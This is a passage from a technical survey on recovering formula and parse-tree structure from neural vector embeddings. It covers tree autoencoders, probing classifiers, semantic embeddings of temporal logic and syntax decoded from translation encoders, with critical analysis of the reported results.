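or about 1 percent. The same calculation shows why the LSTM rebuilt ten times as many Mizar formulas as the transformer with a lead of only five percentage points in symbols. A small improvement per symbol multiplies over the length of the formula.

The table also shows that the errors weren't independent. On the logical-properties data, the transformer's recursive results (99.0 percent of symbols and 91.6 percent of formulas correct) are what independent errors would give if every formula had about nine symbols. Its results from difference training (78.1 and 47.4 percent) would require formulas of only about three symbols. Since the formulas are the same, the errors under difference training must be concentrated in some formulas, with many others entirely right, as one would expect from a method that handles shallow formulas well and fails on deep ones.

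Purgał and colleagues give two reasons for the poor results on Mizar40. The dataset has more formulas, longer formulas and many more distinct symbols, all of which have to fit into vectors of the same size. Its formulas are also more evenly distributed, so a network gains less by learning a few common patterns.

Linear decoders also limit the size of the trees that can be recovered. A chain of linear maps is itself a linear map, so the decoder in effect applies one linear classifier to the formula's vector for each position in the tree. Suppose a tree has a fixed shape and N nodes, each with one of two possible symbols. Each node's classifier needs a flat boundary through the vector space that separates the two symbols. To recover every possible labelling, the N boundaries must divide the space into regions for all 2ᴺ combinations of sides, which is possible in d dimensions only if N is at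 most d. With 128 dimensions, the limit is 128 nodes. A full binary tree of depth 6 fits, with 127 nodes, but one of depth 7 has 255. Counting bits alone would have allowed depth 8. Extra numerical precision can't raise this limit, though a non-linear decoder might. Most real formulas are much sparser than full trees, so the limit probably doesn't explain why the networks stopped at depth 5, but long formulas like those in Mizar may come closer to it.

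A more serious doubt is whether the networks recovered any formulas that were not in their training data. Purgał and colleagues trained the autoencoders on "the entire dataset" with the labels removed, and they describe a split into training, validation and test sets only for the classifiers they trained later. Purgał's 2023 thesis, *Abstract Reasoning with Deep Learning*, reprints the study as a chapter and still names no held-out formulas for the decoding test. The recovery rates are therefore probably for formulas used in training. The article's explanation of the Mizar results, which mentions "memorizing parts of the Mizar dataset", supports this reading.

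If so, the 92 percent result shows that 128 numbers and linear decoders can hold these particular formulas, but not that the encoder learned a general way to pack formulas. The gap between these two abilities can be large, as it was for the sequential RAAM of Blank and colleagues. The Mizar result would also look worse, because the networks would have failed to reproduce even the formulas they trained on.

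### Passing tests without keeping the formula

Purgał and colleagues also froze the encoders and trained new classifiers on the finished vectors. Each classifier was a non-linear network with six layers, so these probes were much more powerful than the linear tree decoders. When a question concerned two formulas, the classifier received both vectors side by side. There were six properties:

- **Subformula:** whether one formula is part of another.
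- **Modus ponens:** whether one formula follows from another in a few steps, using the rule that P and P → Q together give Q.
- **Term or formula:** whether an expression names an object, like union(x, y), or makes a statement.
- **Unifiability:** whether replacing variables can make two terms identical. For f(g(x), y) and f(z, h(0)), replacing z with g(x) and y with h(0) does this.
- **Well-formedness:** whether a string is a grammatical formula at all.
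- **Alpha-equivalence:** whether two formulas differ only in the names of their variables.

The table shows the lowest and highest accuracy among the four encoders, in percent.

| Property | Difference training | Recursive training |
|---|---|---|
| Subformula | 71.1–78.7 | 87.0–92.3 |
| Modus ponens | 49.8–94.1 | 86.6–94.6 |
| Term or formula | 100 | 97.9–100 |
| Unifiability | 98.8–99.1 | 97.5–99.1 |
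| Well-formedness | 96.9–100 | 98.8–100 |
| Alpha-equivalence | 48.3–99.8 | 99.8–100 |

Encoders that lost more than half of the formulas still supported nearly perfect answers to several of these questions, because a yes-or-no answer requires less information than rebuilding every symbol. Purgał and colleagues suggest that the top of the tree, which difference training preserves, is enough to decide some of the properties. The root symbol alone separates terms from formulas. It also settles many cases of unifiability, because two terms that start with different function symbols can never become identical.

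The subformula test depends more on the lower parts of the tree, and recursive training does clearly better on it. But even on this test, a classifier could do quite well by comparing vocabularies and ignoring structure. The negative examples were formulas picked at random, and a random formula will often contain predicates that don't occur in the larger formula.

To test well-formedness, Purgał and colleagues made ungrammatical strings by swapping characters in real formulas. These strings have no tree, so the tree decoders can't have been trained on them. The classifiers still detected the strings almost without error, perhaps only because their vectors looked unlike those of ordinary formulas.

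Two results run in the opposite direction. With difference training, the transformer had the best recovery rate of the four encoders, but the modus ponens classifier trained on its vectors scored 49.8 percent, no better than chance. The LSTM's classifier failed similarly on alpha-equivalence, scoring 48.3 percent, though the other three encoders reached at least 99 percent with similar recovery rates. Training probably went wrong for these two classifiers, since it's hard to believe that their vectors lacked information the others had.

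The researchers trained the classifiers on 80 percent of the examples, used 10 percent for validation, and measured these accuracies on the remaining 10 percent. But they had already trained the encoders, without labels, on the whole collection, including the formulas in the test set.

### Choosing premises for a proof

The most practical test was premise selection, the task of predicting whether a known theorem will be useful in proving a new one. The known theorem is useful in half of the pairs in Mizar40, so guessing gives 50 percent. Classifiers using vectors from recursive training scored 69.6 to 70.4 percent, and those using vectors from difference training scored 66.5 to 68.1 percent.

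With the encoders from difference training, the reported share of Mizar formulas rebuilt rounded to zero, yet these encoders were only two to four points behind on this task. Being able to reconstruct the formula seems to have helped little. The task may depend mostly on which concepts two theorems share, and a rough record of the symbols would be enough to determine that.

For comparison, Purgał and colleagues cite an accuracy of 81 percent for a system whose vectors nobody can decode, described in *Improving Graph Neural Network Representations of Logical Formulae with Subgraph Pooling* (2019). The 11-point gap may not be due to decodability alone, because the two systems differ in several other ways. Purgał (2022) pointed out in *Deep Learning for Automated Theorem Proving* that the 2019 system trained directly on the premise-selection data. The autoencoders learned only to reproduce formulas,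 and their weights stayed fixed while the classifier learned the task. The 2019 system also receives formulas as graphs instead of strings. Its designers expected it to outperform methods that embed the premise and the theorem independently, as the autoencoders do. Nobody has separated these effects, so it is unknown how much decodability itself lowers accuracy.

### Encoders trained on chosen properties

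The autoencoders were this group's second attempt. *Property Preserving Encoding of First-order Logic* (Parsert, Autherith and Kaliszyk, 2020) had trained encoders directly on the logical properties, without a tree decoder. Each property had its own small classifier, and the encoder learned from the sum of their errors. The 2021 article includes this work as its "explicit" approach and the autoencoders as its "implicit" one.

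Parsert and colleagues had to choose how powerful to make the classifiers, as designers of probes do, and settled on two layers. A single-layer classifier would force the encoder to represent each property in a simple form, while one with many layers might learn the task by itself and leave the encoder almost unchanged.

Their test was harder than the later one because they trained on formulas from graph theory and set theory and tested on category theory, which shares almost no terms with the other two. Some encoders transferred well. A convolutional network reached 99.2 percent on modus ponens, and an LSTM reached 83.3 percent on alpha-equivalence. But no LSTM got above 54 percent on modus ponens or well-formedness, and no encoder of either kind got above 69 percent at deciding whether one formula was part of another. The autoencoders scored much higher, but on a random split of familiar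 material, so their scores don't show that autoencoding preserves these properties better.

An encoder trained on chosen properties may keep those and discard everything else. To check this, Parsert and colleagues fitted linear models to the frozen vectors to predict properties the encoder hadn't been trained on. A linear support vector machine detected the presence of connectives such as ∧ and → with 85 percent accuracy, and a linear regression, after rounding, gave the correct number of quantifiers in 94 percent of cases. These figures are for a convolutional network with extra layers on top. When the encoder also compressed its output into a shorter vector, the accuracies fell to 70 and 84 percent.

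These results show that the vectors kept more information than their training required. They give little evidence that the vectors kept tree structure, because one can detect a connective or count quantifiers from an unordered list of the formula's symbols. The 85 percent figure is also hard to judge without knowing how common each connective is.

Parsert and colleagues also looked at which expressions had the most similar vectors. The nearest neighbour of union(intersection(D, F), intersection(D, I)) was union(intersection(D, F), difference(D, F)), which has the same top symbol and first subtree. The second nearest was unordered_pair(empty_set, singleton(C)), which has neither. The nearest neighbours of a single variable were other variables. Parsert and colleagues noted that similar strings tended to stay close together even when they appeared in different places in the expression. This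 similarity is useful, but it doesn't establish that a decoder could tell those places apart.

A more direct test would have been to freeze these encoders and train the top-symbol and subtree decoders on their vectors. This would have shown whether an encoder trained for logical tasks keeps the tree structure without also being trained to make it decodable. The autoencoder experiments can't show this because they trained the encoder and decoders together.

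### Later tree autoencoders

Mežnar, Džeroski and Todorovski (2023) provide better evidence on unseen trees in *Efficient Generator of Mathematical Expressions for Symbolic Regression*. Symbolic regression is the search for a formula that fits a set of measurements, and they wanted a vector space in which a program could search for such formulas. Their autoencoder, HVAE, works on expressions like x + cos x. The encoder receives each expression's tree and combines the vectors of subtrees from the leaves upward, so it doesn't have to find the tree in a string.

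The decoder works from the root down, producing a symbol and two child vectors at each node, as in the scheme of Purgał and colleagues. A non-linear unit computes the child vectors and also takes the predicted symbol as input. Training sums the symbol errors over the nodes of the true tree, so it closely resembles recursive training. HVAE is also a variational autoencoder, so its encoder outputs a distribution over vectors instead of a single vector. An extra term in the loss pulls these distributions towards a standard normal distribution, so that points between known expressions also decode to sensible expressions.

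Mežnar and colleagues measured errors by edit distance, the number of symbols that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn the output into the original. They used five-fold cross-validation, so they tested each expression only with a model that had not been trained on it. With vectors of 128 numbers, the average distance was 0.076 for arithmetic expressions of height up to 4, 0.079 for height up to 5, and 0.501 for height up to 7. They count height in nodes, so their height of 7 is a depth of 6 in this report.

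Any error gives an expression an edit distance of at least 1, so the averages imply that HVAE exactly recovered at least 92 percent of the unseen expressions at depths up to 4, and at least half at depths up to 6. These results extend to slightly greater depths than those of the formula autoencoders and, unlike them, clearly apply to new inputs. However, HVAE's language is far smaller. Its arithmetic expressions contain only constants, variables and five operators, while the formula autoencoders had to handle the vocabulary of whole mathematical libraries.

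With so few symbols, the vectors were larger than they needed to be. The error stayed low with as few as 32 numbers per vector and rose quickly below that. HVAE with 16 numbers did at least as well as two other autoencoders with 256, one working on character strings and the other on sequences of grammar rules. Mežnar and colleagues attribute this to the tree-shaped encoder, which gives a subexpression the same code wherever it occurs.

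Grammar rules can still help when they follow the tree. In *Tree Echo State Autoencoders with Grammars*, the encoder parses ∧(x, ¬(y)) with a numbered rule for each symbol: rule 1 for ∧, 3 for ¬, 4 for x and 5 for y. Each rule r has its own function fᵣ, and the formula's vector is f₁(f₄(), f₃(f₅())). *Recursive Tree Grammar Autoencoders* (2020) makes these functions trainable. Its decoder picks grammar rules one at a time, and training penalises every wrong choice. A rule fixes the number and type of a node's children, so the decoder can produce the wrong formula but not one that breaks the grammar.

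Computer programs make much larger trees. *Autoencoders as Tools for Program Synthesis* reports tests on about 60,000 unseen C++ programs with up to 750 nodes. BLEU-4 scores reconstructions from 0 to 1 by how many short runs of tokens they share with the originals. The best tree autoencoder, with vectors of 150 numbers, had a BLEU-4 score of 0.355 on programs of up to 250 tokens and 0.138 on those with more than 500. The share of reconstructions that compiled fell from 59 to 5 percent.

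Even these scores overstate how much the vector contributes. C++ programs share many features, such as a main function and standard input and output, and a decoder can learn to produce these whatever vector it gets. When the researchers fed the decoder random vectors, it still scored 0.137 on the small programs and 0.068 on the large ones. Subtracting these scores leaves 0.218 and 0.070 as the actual vector's contribution. For a rival model that treated programs as plain sequences, the same subtraction left nothing on the large programs.

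Longer vectors didn't help either. The tree autoencoder's overall BLEU-4 score fell from 0.243 with 150 numbers to 0.096 with 800. The researchers had enlarged the rest of the network along with the vector. They suspected that the stronger decoder had begun to rely on its own predictions instead of the vector, but they didn't test this.

The same danger affects newer decoders that write out a tree as a sequence. *Learning Sparse Decision Trees via Transformer Variational Auto-Encoders* (2026) describes a transformer that generates a decision tree token by token. It receives the tree's vector at every layer, along with all the tokens produced so far. This avoids passing an increasingly inaccurate vector from parent to child, but it also gives the decoder plenty of information besides the vector. To keep the vector in use, the designers can adjust the weight of the variational term during training.

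*Hierarchical Token Merging with Recursive Autoencoders for Unsupervised Grammar Induction* (2026) returns to separate vectors for each subtree, this time for sentences, and combines the two losses of Purgał and colleagues. For a given tree, the loss is

L = γ · (word errors) + η · (average of ‖L̂ₘ − Lₘ‖² + ‖R̂ₘ − Rₘ‖² over all merges m) + β · (information cost).

The word errors come from decoding the whole sentence from the root vector alone, as in recursive training. The middle term compares each pair of extracted child vectors, L̂ₘ and R̂ₘ, with the pair that the encoder had merged, as in difference training. The encoder learns only from the word errors and the information cost, so it can't lower the middle term by making its vectors easier to match. The main models in this work score every possible tree for a sentence instead of receiving one, on the assumption that merging words along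 grammatical lines is the most efficient way to pack a sentence into one vector.

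## Decoding formula vectors that encode meaning rather than wording

Autoencoder training pushes a network to keep the exact wording of a formula, but sometimes only the meaning matters. For example, an engineer looking for a rule that separates healthy signals from faulty ones can use any formula with the right meaning. Several groups have therefore built embeddings that map formulas with the same meaning to the same vector, and some have tried to decode these vectors back into formulas.

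### When two formulas share a vector

The formulas ¬(a ∧ b) and (¬a) ∨ (¬b) are both true exactly when at least one of a and b is false. Their trees differ at the root, which is ¬ in the first and ∨ in the second. If an encoder gives both formulas the same vector, no decoder can reliably recover the original formula from that vector alone.

The two-part decoder of Purgał and colleagues can't even be defined here. The top symbol of v would have to be both ¬ and ∨, and the first subtree decoder would have to return the vectors of both a ∧ b and ¬a. The reversibility criterion therefore has to change. For an encoder e and a decoder d, the old demand was

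d(e(T)) = T,

and the new one is

d(e(T)) ≡ T,

where ≡ means that the two formulas are true in the same situations.

Recovering a formula's wording can be much harder than recovering its meaning. Allamanis, Chanthirasegaran and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Continuous Semantic Representations of Symbolic Expressions*, generated 257,784 logical expressions with three variables, which had only 232 different meanings. If all expressions with the same meaning had the same vector, a deterministic decoder could reproduce at most 232 of the originals, or 0.09 percent. It could still return an expression with the correct meaning every time.

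### Training equivalent expressions to meet

Allamanis and colleagues built on *Learning to Discover Efficient Mathematical Identities* (2014), which grouped equivalent expressions into classes and trained a network to predict an expression's class. Their network, EqNet, combines subtree vectors from the leaves upward and learns to assign the resulting vector to the right class.

Ordinary tree networks tended to put similarly written expressions close together. For a + (c · (a + c)), the nearest neighbour in one such network was a + (c · (b + c)), which differs by one letter and means something else. To counter this, Allamanis and colleagues added a small autoencoder at each inner node. It takes the vectors of the node and its children with some numbers erased, compresses them, and rebuilds the children and then the parent. This is meant to exploit the way the meanings of a node and its children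 constrain each other. For example, if F ∨ G is true and F is false, then G must be true. They called this property reversibility, but it is weaker than the reversibility discussed so far, because the autoencoder sees the children as well as the parent.

The vectors were tested by checking their nearest neighbours rather than by decoding them. On the dataset of 257,784 expressions, an average of 58 percent of an expression's five nearest neighbours shared its meaning, compared with at most 17 percent for the other methods. Both figures are for meanings absent from training. On a similar dataset without implication and exclusive "or", the figure was 97 percent.

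*E-Gen* (2025) builds the relaxed criterion into a decoder's training. The network receives one expression and has to write out a different, equivalent one.

### Comparing formulas by how signals satisfy them

Signal temporal logic describes how quantities change over time. For example,

F[0,10] (τ ≥ 25 ∧ G[0,60] τ ≥ 22)

says that within 10 minutes the temperature τ will reach 25 degrees and then stay at 22 or above for an hour. F means "eventually" and G means "always", each within the given time window.

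A signal can satisfy such a formula narrowly or by a wide margin. This margin, the robustness ρ, is positive when the signal satisfies the formula and negative when it violates it. It follows simple rules:

ρ(x ≥ θ) = x − θ

ρ(¬φ) = −ρ(φ)

ρ(φ ∧ ψ) = min(ρ(φ), ρ(ψ))

ρ(φ ∨ ψ) = max(ρ(φ), ρ(ψ))

"Eventually" takes the maximum over its time window and "always" the minimum.

If a has robustness 2, −1 and 3 on three signals, and b has 1, 2 and −2, then ¬(a ∧ b) has robustness −min(2, 1) = −1 on the first signal, and 1 and 2 on the other two. (¬a) ∨ (¬b) has the same three values, with the first computed as max(−2, −1) = −1. The two formulas agree on every signal because −min(u, v) equals max(−u, −v).

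Bortolussi, Gallo and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Model Checking and the Kernel Trick for Signal Temporal Logic*, turned this into a similarity measure. They sampled 10,000 signals, favouring simple ones that vary little and seldom change direction. Each formula φ then has a list r(φ) of 10,000 robustness values, and the cosine between two lists measures how alike the formulas are:

cos(φ, ψ) = r(φ) · r(ψ) / (‖r(φ)‖ ‖r(ψ)‖).

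A further step sharpens the measure. In the version that *Distilling Formal Logic into Neural Spaces* gives, it is

k(φ, ψ) = exp(−(1 − cos(φ, ψ)) / 0.2).

To get a vector of fixed length, one chooses D anchor formulas ψ₁, …, ψ_D and records the similarity to each:

e(φ) = (k(φ, ψ₁), …, k(φ, ψ_D)).

In the three-signal example, with a and b as the only anchors, the cosines are 0.33 and −0.41. Both ¬(a ∧ b) and (¬a) ∨ (¬b) get the vector (0.035, 0.0009). This encoder involves no training.

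These vectors don't capture logical equivalence exactly. The formulas a ∨ ¬a and b ∨ ¬b are both always true, but their vectors usually differ because the robustness of the first is the size of a's margin and that of the second is the size of b's. Formulas with different meanings can also have nearly identical vectors. The sampled signals typically stay between −3 and 3, so almost none satisfies x ≥ 10 or x ≥ 10,000,000. Bortolussi and colleagues also squash robustness into the range from −1 to 1, which makes the vectors for these two formulas almost identical, so a decoder might return one formula in place of the other. Recovering a formula "up to equivalence" therefore means recovering one that behaves similarly on the kind of signals in the sample.

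Saveri, Nenzi and colleagues (2024), in *stl2vec*, compressed such vectors to ten numbers and found that distances between the compressed vectors still had a correlation of 0.97 with distances between the robustness lists. For formulas with three variables, they could interpret the seven leading directions, all of which describe the formula's behavior rather than its tree. One follows the formula's median robustness, three follow how much its robustness varies, and three follow how much each variable matters.

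### First attempts to get a formula back

In *Towards Invertible Semantic-Preserving Embeddings of Logical Formulae*, Saveri and Bortolussi (2023) started with propositional logic, where each variable is true or false. They measured similarity as the share of truth assignments on which two formulas agree minus the share on which they disagree, so a similarity of 0.8 means the formulas agree on 90 percent of assignments.

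The decoder received two vectors, one that a graph network computed from the formula's tree and one that encoded the formula's meaning. On formulas with up to five variables, it reproduced the exact tree 87 percent of the time. A version without the meaning vector did so 94 percent of the time, so exact recovery evidently depended on the tree vector.

A second test came closer to decoding from meaning alone by keeping the meaning vector and replacing the tree vector with random draws. Formulas decoded from the same meaning vector had an average similarity of 0.80 to one another, compared with 0.17 for random formulas. Five variables have 32 possible truth assignments, so these formulas typically disagreed on about three of them. The method scaled poorly beyond five variables.

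Saveri and Bortolussi (2024) later avoided training a decoder for signal temporal logic. In *Retrieval-Augmented Mining of Temporal Logic Specifications from Data*, they stored millions of formulas with their vectors and returned the one whose vector was nearest to the query. This method always returns a valid formula, but it can return only formulas already in the database.

### A Transformer that writes out the formula

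In *Bridging Logic and Learning*, Candussio, Saveri and colleagues (2025) trained a Transformer decoder to invert the anchor-based vectors. The decoder writes a formula one token at a time, using the vector and the tokens it has already written. They trained it on 78,000 formulas and tested it on 3,000, spread evenly over depths 2 to 7.

The decoder learned to write valid formulas after about one epoch, or pass through the training data. By about one and a half epochs, the best model wrote only valid formulas. Validity alone is weak evidence of what the vector encodes, since a decoder can learn the grammar without using the vector. The decoder took about ten epochs to learn to match the meaning. The table compares the best model, which used vectors of 1,024 numbers, with the lookup database. "Disagreement" is the share of signals that satisfy one formula but not the other.

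| Method | Median cosine | Median disagreement | Median distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup database | 0.926 | 9.1% | 28.1 |
| Transformer, about 10 epochs | 0.972 | 4.2% | 17.6 |
| Transformer, about 20 epochs | 0.985 | 2.7% | 12.7 |

The cosine here compares the robustness lists of the original and decoded formulas. A value of 1 means that the same signals satisfy both, though perhaps by different margins. Values a little below 1 can hide real differences. Suppose one formula says that a signal starts at 0 or above, and another says 0.57 or above. Starting values in the sample follow a standard normal distribution, so the cosine of the raw robustness values is

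1 / √(1 + 0.57²) ≈ 0.87,

yet the formulas disagree on 22 percent of signals. These two have the same tree apart from one number, while the two versions of "not both a and b" have different trees and a cosine of exactly 1. The score measures behaviour only.

The medians also leave out some bad failures. After 20 epochs, the worst 1 percent of the Transformer's outputs disagreed with the original on at least 66 percent of signals, compared with at least 48 percent for the lookup database.

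Candussio and colleagues also used harder test sets. On 500 formulas of depth 8, the database did best, followed closely by the models trained on the most varied formulas. Every Transformer beat the database on 400 formulas that it handled especially badly, but choosing cases where one method fails favours any competitor, so this result is weaker evidence for the Transformers than it seems.

The decoded formulas tended to be simpler than the originals. Candussio and colleagues think this is because the training set contained mostly short formulas, including some with similar meanings but very different structures. If so, the decoder gets a formula's rough meaning from the vector but phrases it according to the training data, so the output tree is poor evidence about the original tree.

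For some uses this is an advantage. Candussio and colleagues searched the vector space for formulas that separate normal from abnormal signals, and the best ones they decoded had at most three nodes. *Vector space embeddings of modal logic formulas* (2026) proposes vectors as a fast route to minimization (finding a shorter equivalent formula), which would not work with a decoder that reproduced the original wording.

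### Decoding a learned encoder

Computing anchor-based vectors takes a lot of computation because every formula must be evaluated on thousands of signals. *Distilling Formal Logic into Neural Spaces* replaces this calculation with a Transformer encoder that takes the formula's text as input. The encoder is trained so that the dot product of any two vectors matches the similarity k of their formulas. The training data include many rewrites, such as splitting "always within [0,10]" into "always within [0,4], always within [0,6]". This split adds a level to the tree without changing the meaning, so a decoder could not recover even the tree's depth from a vector that encoded only meaning.

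The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a decoder like the one from 2025 on its vectors. After five epochs, the median cosine was 0.869. They compare this with 0.926 to 0.985 for the earlier work, but the 0.926 came from the lookup database. The Transformers in the 2025 comparison scored between 0.952 and 0.985, depending on vector length and training time.

A cosine of 0.87 is less impressive than it looks, because about one random formula in twenty scored 0.86 or higher in the 2025 study. If the newer test was similar, the typical decoded formula was clearly related to the original but often not equivalent to it.

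The lower score has at least two possible reasons. One is the shorter training. The 2025 study gives cosines only after about ten and twenty epochs, so it is unclear whether the learned vectors are quicker to decode. Another is that the encoder loses some of the meaning. Small networks trained to predict a formula's average robustness made predictions that had a correlation of 0.91 with the true values when they used the learned vectors, compared with 0.999 when they used the original similarities.

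The distance figures seem to favour the newer system, with a median of 2.18 against 12 to 28, but they aren't comparable. The distance between two robustness lists is

√( Σᵢ (ρ(φ, ξᵢ) − ρ(φ̂, ξᵢ))² ),

where φ̂ is the decoded formula and the sum runs over all signals ξᵢ. If the formulas differ by 0.1 on every signal, the distance is 3.2 with 1,000 signals and 10 with 10,000. Doubling all the robustness values would also double the distance, whereas the cosine would stay the same in both cases. *Distilling Formal Logic into Neural Spaces* itself attributes the smaller distance to different scaling.

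Neither study reports how often the decoder returned the original formula symbol for symbol (syntactic match). The 2025 study reports the share of valid outputs and compares the distributions of depth and length, but the distributions can agree even if every individual tree is wrong. A low match rate would not count as a failure for the anchor-based vectors, since equivalent formulas often share a vector.

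Syntactic match would be more informative for the learned encoder. Equivalent formulas had an average similarity of 0.966 instead of 1, so their vectors may retain traces of the wording. *Distilling Formal Logic into Neural Spaces* concludes that the vectors contain rich structural information, but a robustness score can't establish that. One could test this by checking whether a classifier can distinguish vectors of ¬(a ∧ b) from vectors of (¬a) ∨ (¬b), with many different formulas in place of a and b.

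## Parse trees read out of a translation system's sentence vector

A translation system is trained only to produce the right words in the other language. If a decoder can still rebuild a sentence's parse tree from the system's vector, the encoder has kept the tree as a by-product. Shi, Padhi and Knight (2016) tested for this in *Does String-Based Neural MT Learn Source Syntax?* ("MT" is machine translation). They trained encoders for several tasks, froze them, and trained a new decoder on each encoder's vectors to write out the constituency tree. Parsert and colleagues didn't test their formula encoders this way, though they could have.

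### Encoders trained to translate, copy or parse

Every network in the study was a pair of LSTMs, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder read an English sentence word by word through two layers of 1,000 units. Its state after the last word served as the sentence vector, although each layer actually had its own vector. The decoder started from that state and produced the output one symbol at a time.

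Two encoders learned to translate English, one into French and one into German. A third learned to copy English sentences, and a fourth copied sentences whose words Shi and colleagues had scrambled. The fifth learned to parse, and it was the upper bound because it was trained to output the tree. The copying encoders were lower bounds because a network can repeat a list of words without learning how they group. The third encoder and the German one each learned from four million English sentences in the same English–German collection, so they differ mainly in what their decoders had to produce.

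All five networks lacked attention, which by then was a common part of translation systems. With attention, the decoder looks back at the encoder's state hᵢ for every word i before it writes each symbol. It gives each state a weight aᵢ and adds them up:

d′ = Σᵢ aᵢhᵢ.

In *Grammar as a Foreign Language*, Vinyals, Kaiser and colleagues (2014) trained a parser with attention and found that the attention weights concentrate almost entirely on one word at a time, moving through the sentence from first to last. Such a decoder can take much of the tree from the separate word states, so the final state might hold very little of it. Shi and colleagues left attention out so that all the information had to pass through the sentence vector, which makes long sentences harder to parse.

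### Voice and the top of the tree

The simplest test was predicting from a sentence's vector whether the sentence is active ("the dog chased the cat") or passive ("the cat was chased by the dog"). Shi and colleagues labelled 10,000 sentences and trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier, on 9,000 of the vectors. The classifier was right on 92.8 percent of the other 1,000 sentences with vectors from a French translation encoder, and on 82.7 percent with vectors from a copying encoder. Always answering "active" would have been right on 82.8 percent, so with the copying vectors the classifier did no better than that baseline.

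Of the five encoders, those trained on translation and parsing reached about 95 percent on voice and tense, while the two copying encoders stayed near the majority baseline. Shi and colleagues repeatedly removed the units with the smallest weights until ten of the 1,000 were left. Those ten did almost as well on voice and tense as the full set.

A harder test was to predict the top-level constituent sequence, which is the labels of the root's children from left to right. "The dog slept" has the sequence NP-VP (a noun phrase, then a verb phrase), and "in the morning the dog slept" has PP-NP-VP, which starts with a prepositional phrase. The classifier had to choose among the 19 most common sequences and "other". All five encoders beat the majority baseline on this test, although the translation encoders did much better than the copying ones. The copying vectors therefore contain some syntactic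 information that even a linear probe can recover. *What you can cram into a single vector* (2018) later included a version of this test in a benchmark.

### Writing a tree as a string

For the full tree, the decoder needs a way to write a branching structure one symbol at a time. Vinyals and colleagues had solved this by walking through the tree depth-first and writing a bracket whenever a phrase opens or closes. "The dog chased the cat" becomes

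(S (NP DT NN )NP (VP VBD (NP DT NN )NP )VP )S

where DT is a determiner, NN a noun and VBD a past-tense verb. The string determines the tree completely, provided the brackets match. The decoder of Shi and colleagues had an output vocabulary of only 121 symbols, so it wrote part-of-speech tags at the leaves and no words.

For each frozen encoder, they trained this decoder from random weights on 8.16 million parsed sentences. The Charniak-Johnson parser produced eight million of the trees. Decoders of this kind need that much data. The attention-free network of Vinyals and colleagues scored below 70 on the measure described next when trained on 40,000 hand-parsed sentences, and 90.5 when trained on about seven million machine-parsed ones.

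A non-linear decoder trained on eight million examples can do a good deal of parsing itself. Shi and colleagues therefore based their conclusions on comparisons with the two bounds rather than on absolute scores alone. They used the same tree decoder design and training data for every encoder, so the decoder's power alone can't explain why one encoder's vectors give better trees than another's.

### Labelled F1 and tree edit distance

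Labelled F1 compares phrases. A phrase in the decoded tree counts as correct if the true tree has one with the same label, the same first word and the same last word. Part-of-speech tags don't count. The true tree for "the dog chased the cat" has four phrases: S over words 1–5, NP over 1–2, VP over 3–5 and NP over 4–5. Suppose the decoder writes

(S (NP DT NN VBD )NP (NP DT NN )NP )S

with S over 1–5, NP over 1–3 and NP over 4–5. Two of its three phrases are correct, so precision P is 2/3. It has found two of the four true phrases, so recall R is 1/2. F1 combines the two:

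F1 = 2PR / (P + R) ≈ 0.57,

or 57 on the usual scale of 0 to 100.

*Revisiting the tree edit distance and its backtracing* (Paaßen, 2018) defines tree edit distance as the smallest number of nodes that must be deleted, inserted or replaced to turn one tree into another. When a node is deleted, its children move up to its parent. We can turn the true tree into the wrong one above by deleting VP, deleting VBD, and inserting VBD again at the end of the first noun phrase. No shorter sequence of edits does this, so the distance is 3.

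The two measures can give very different results. If the decoder drops only the first determiner, its tree is one edit away from the correct one. But every later word has moved up one place, so the phrases now cover words 1–4, 1–1, 2–4 and 3–4, and none matches a phrase in the correct tree. EVALB, the standard scoring program, doesn't score such trees at all. Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *jp-evalb* that it assumes both trees have the same leaves, and they offer a version that aligns the words first. That wouldn't help here, because the decoded trees contain no words to align.

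### How good the trees were

The test set was the 2,416 sentences in section 23 of the *Wall Street Journal* part of the Penn Treebank, a collection of hand-parsed English. The last two columns cover 569 sentences for which all five systems produced a tree that EVALB accepts.

| Encoder trained to | F1 | Trees scored for F1 | Average edit distance | F1, shared sentences | Tags correct, shared sentences (%) |
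|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parse | 89.6 | 2,362 | 11.5 | 93.8 | 96.0 |
| Translate into French | 79.3 | 1,093 | 17.8 | 86.6 | 87.1 |
| Translate into German | 80.3 | 974 | 17.1 | 85.4 | 85.3 |
| Copy | 59.4 | 796 | 31.3 | 70.9 | 68.0 |
| Copy scrambled sentences | 46.6 | 818 | 34.4 | 58.7 | 54.3 |

The F1 of 80 for German is not directly comparable to the trained parser's 90, because it covers only 40 percent of the sentences while the parser's covers 98 percent. Most of the missing trees had the wrong number of leaves, an error that is more likely with long sentences, so the F1 scores of the four frozen encoders mainly reflect the easier sentences in the test.

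Using only the shared sentences removes this unfairness, though they are short, averaging 12.5 words against 23.5 for the whole test set. The French encoder scores higher than the German one on these sentences; the German encoder's small lead in the first column came from a smaller set of trees. The gap between German translation and copying shrinks from 21 points to 14, which is still large. Both translation encoders still score between the copying encoders and the parser on every measure.

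Edit distance covers nearly all the sentences, because the decoders almost always closed their brackets properly, and the two built on copying encoders always did. The distances need to be judged against the size of the trees. Park and colleagues list five sentences from this test set, which together have 101 phrases and 140 words. At that rate, a typical tree has about 40 nodes, counting the tags, so the copying encoder's average distance of 31 is very poor.

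But the parser's own distance of 11.5 is suspiciously high. At an F1 of 90, it should miss about two of a typical tree's 17 phrases, add about two wrong ones, and get perhaps one tag wrong, or about five edits in total. The software may be partly responsible. The package that Shi and colleagues used, which Henderson and Johnson describe in *Zhang-Shasha*, compares labels letter by letter if an optional module is installed, and changing NN to VBD then counts as more than one edit. Shi and colleagues don't say whether they had it installed, so it's safer to treat the distances only as a ranking.

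### Which parts of the tree went wrong

One parsing mistake can make many phrases wrong. In "He was named chief executive officer of Applied in 1986", attaching "in 1986" to "Applied" instead of "named" causes seven phrase errors. In *Parser Showdown at the Wall Street Corral*, Kummerfeld, Hall and colleagues (2012) described a program that repairs a wrong tree by moving subtrees and adding or deleting nodes, then groups the errors that share a cause. Shi and colleagues ran it on the 569 shared sentences.

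For most types of error, trees decoded from the translation vectors had one to three times as many phrase errors as the parser's trees. "Sense confusion", where the main word of a phrase gets the wrong part of speech, increased far more. For example, tagging the preposition "beyond" as an adverb makes the prepositional phrase disappear. The parser made 0.06 such errors per sentence, and the decoder for the French encoder made 16.6 times as many, or nearly one per sentence. Across the eleven listed types, the parser made 1.1 errors per sentence and the decoder for the French encoder made 2.9, with sense confusion accounting for about half of the increase.

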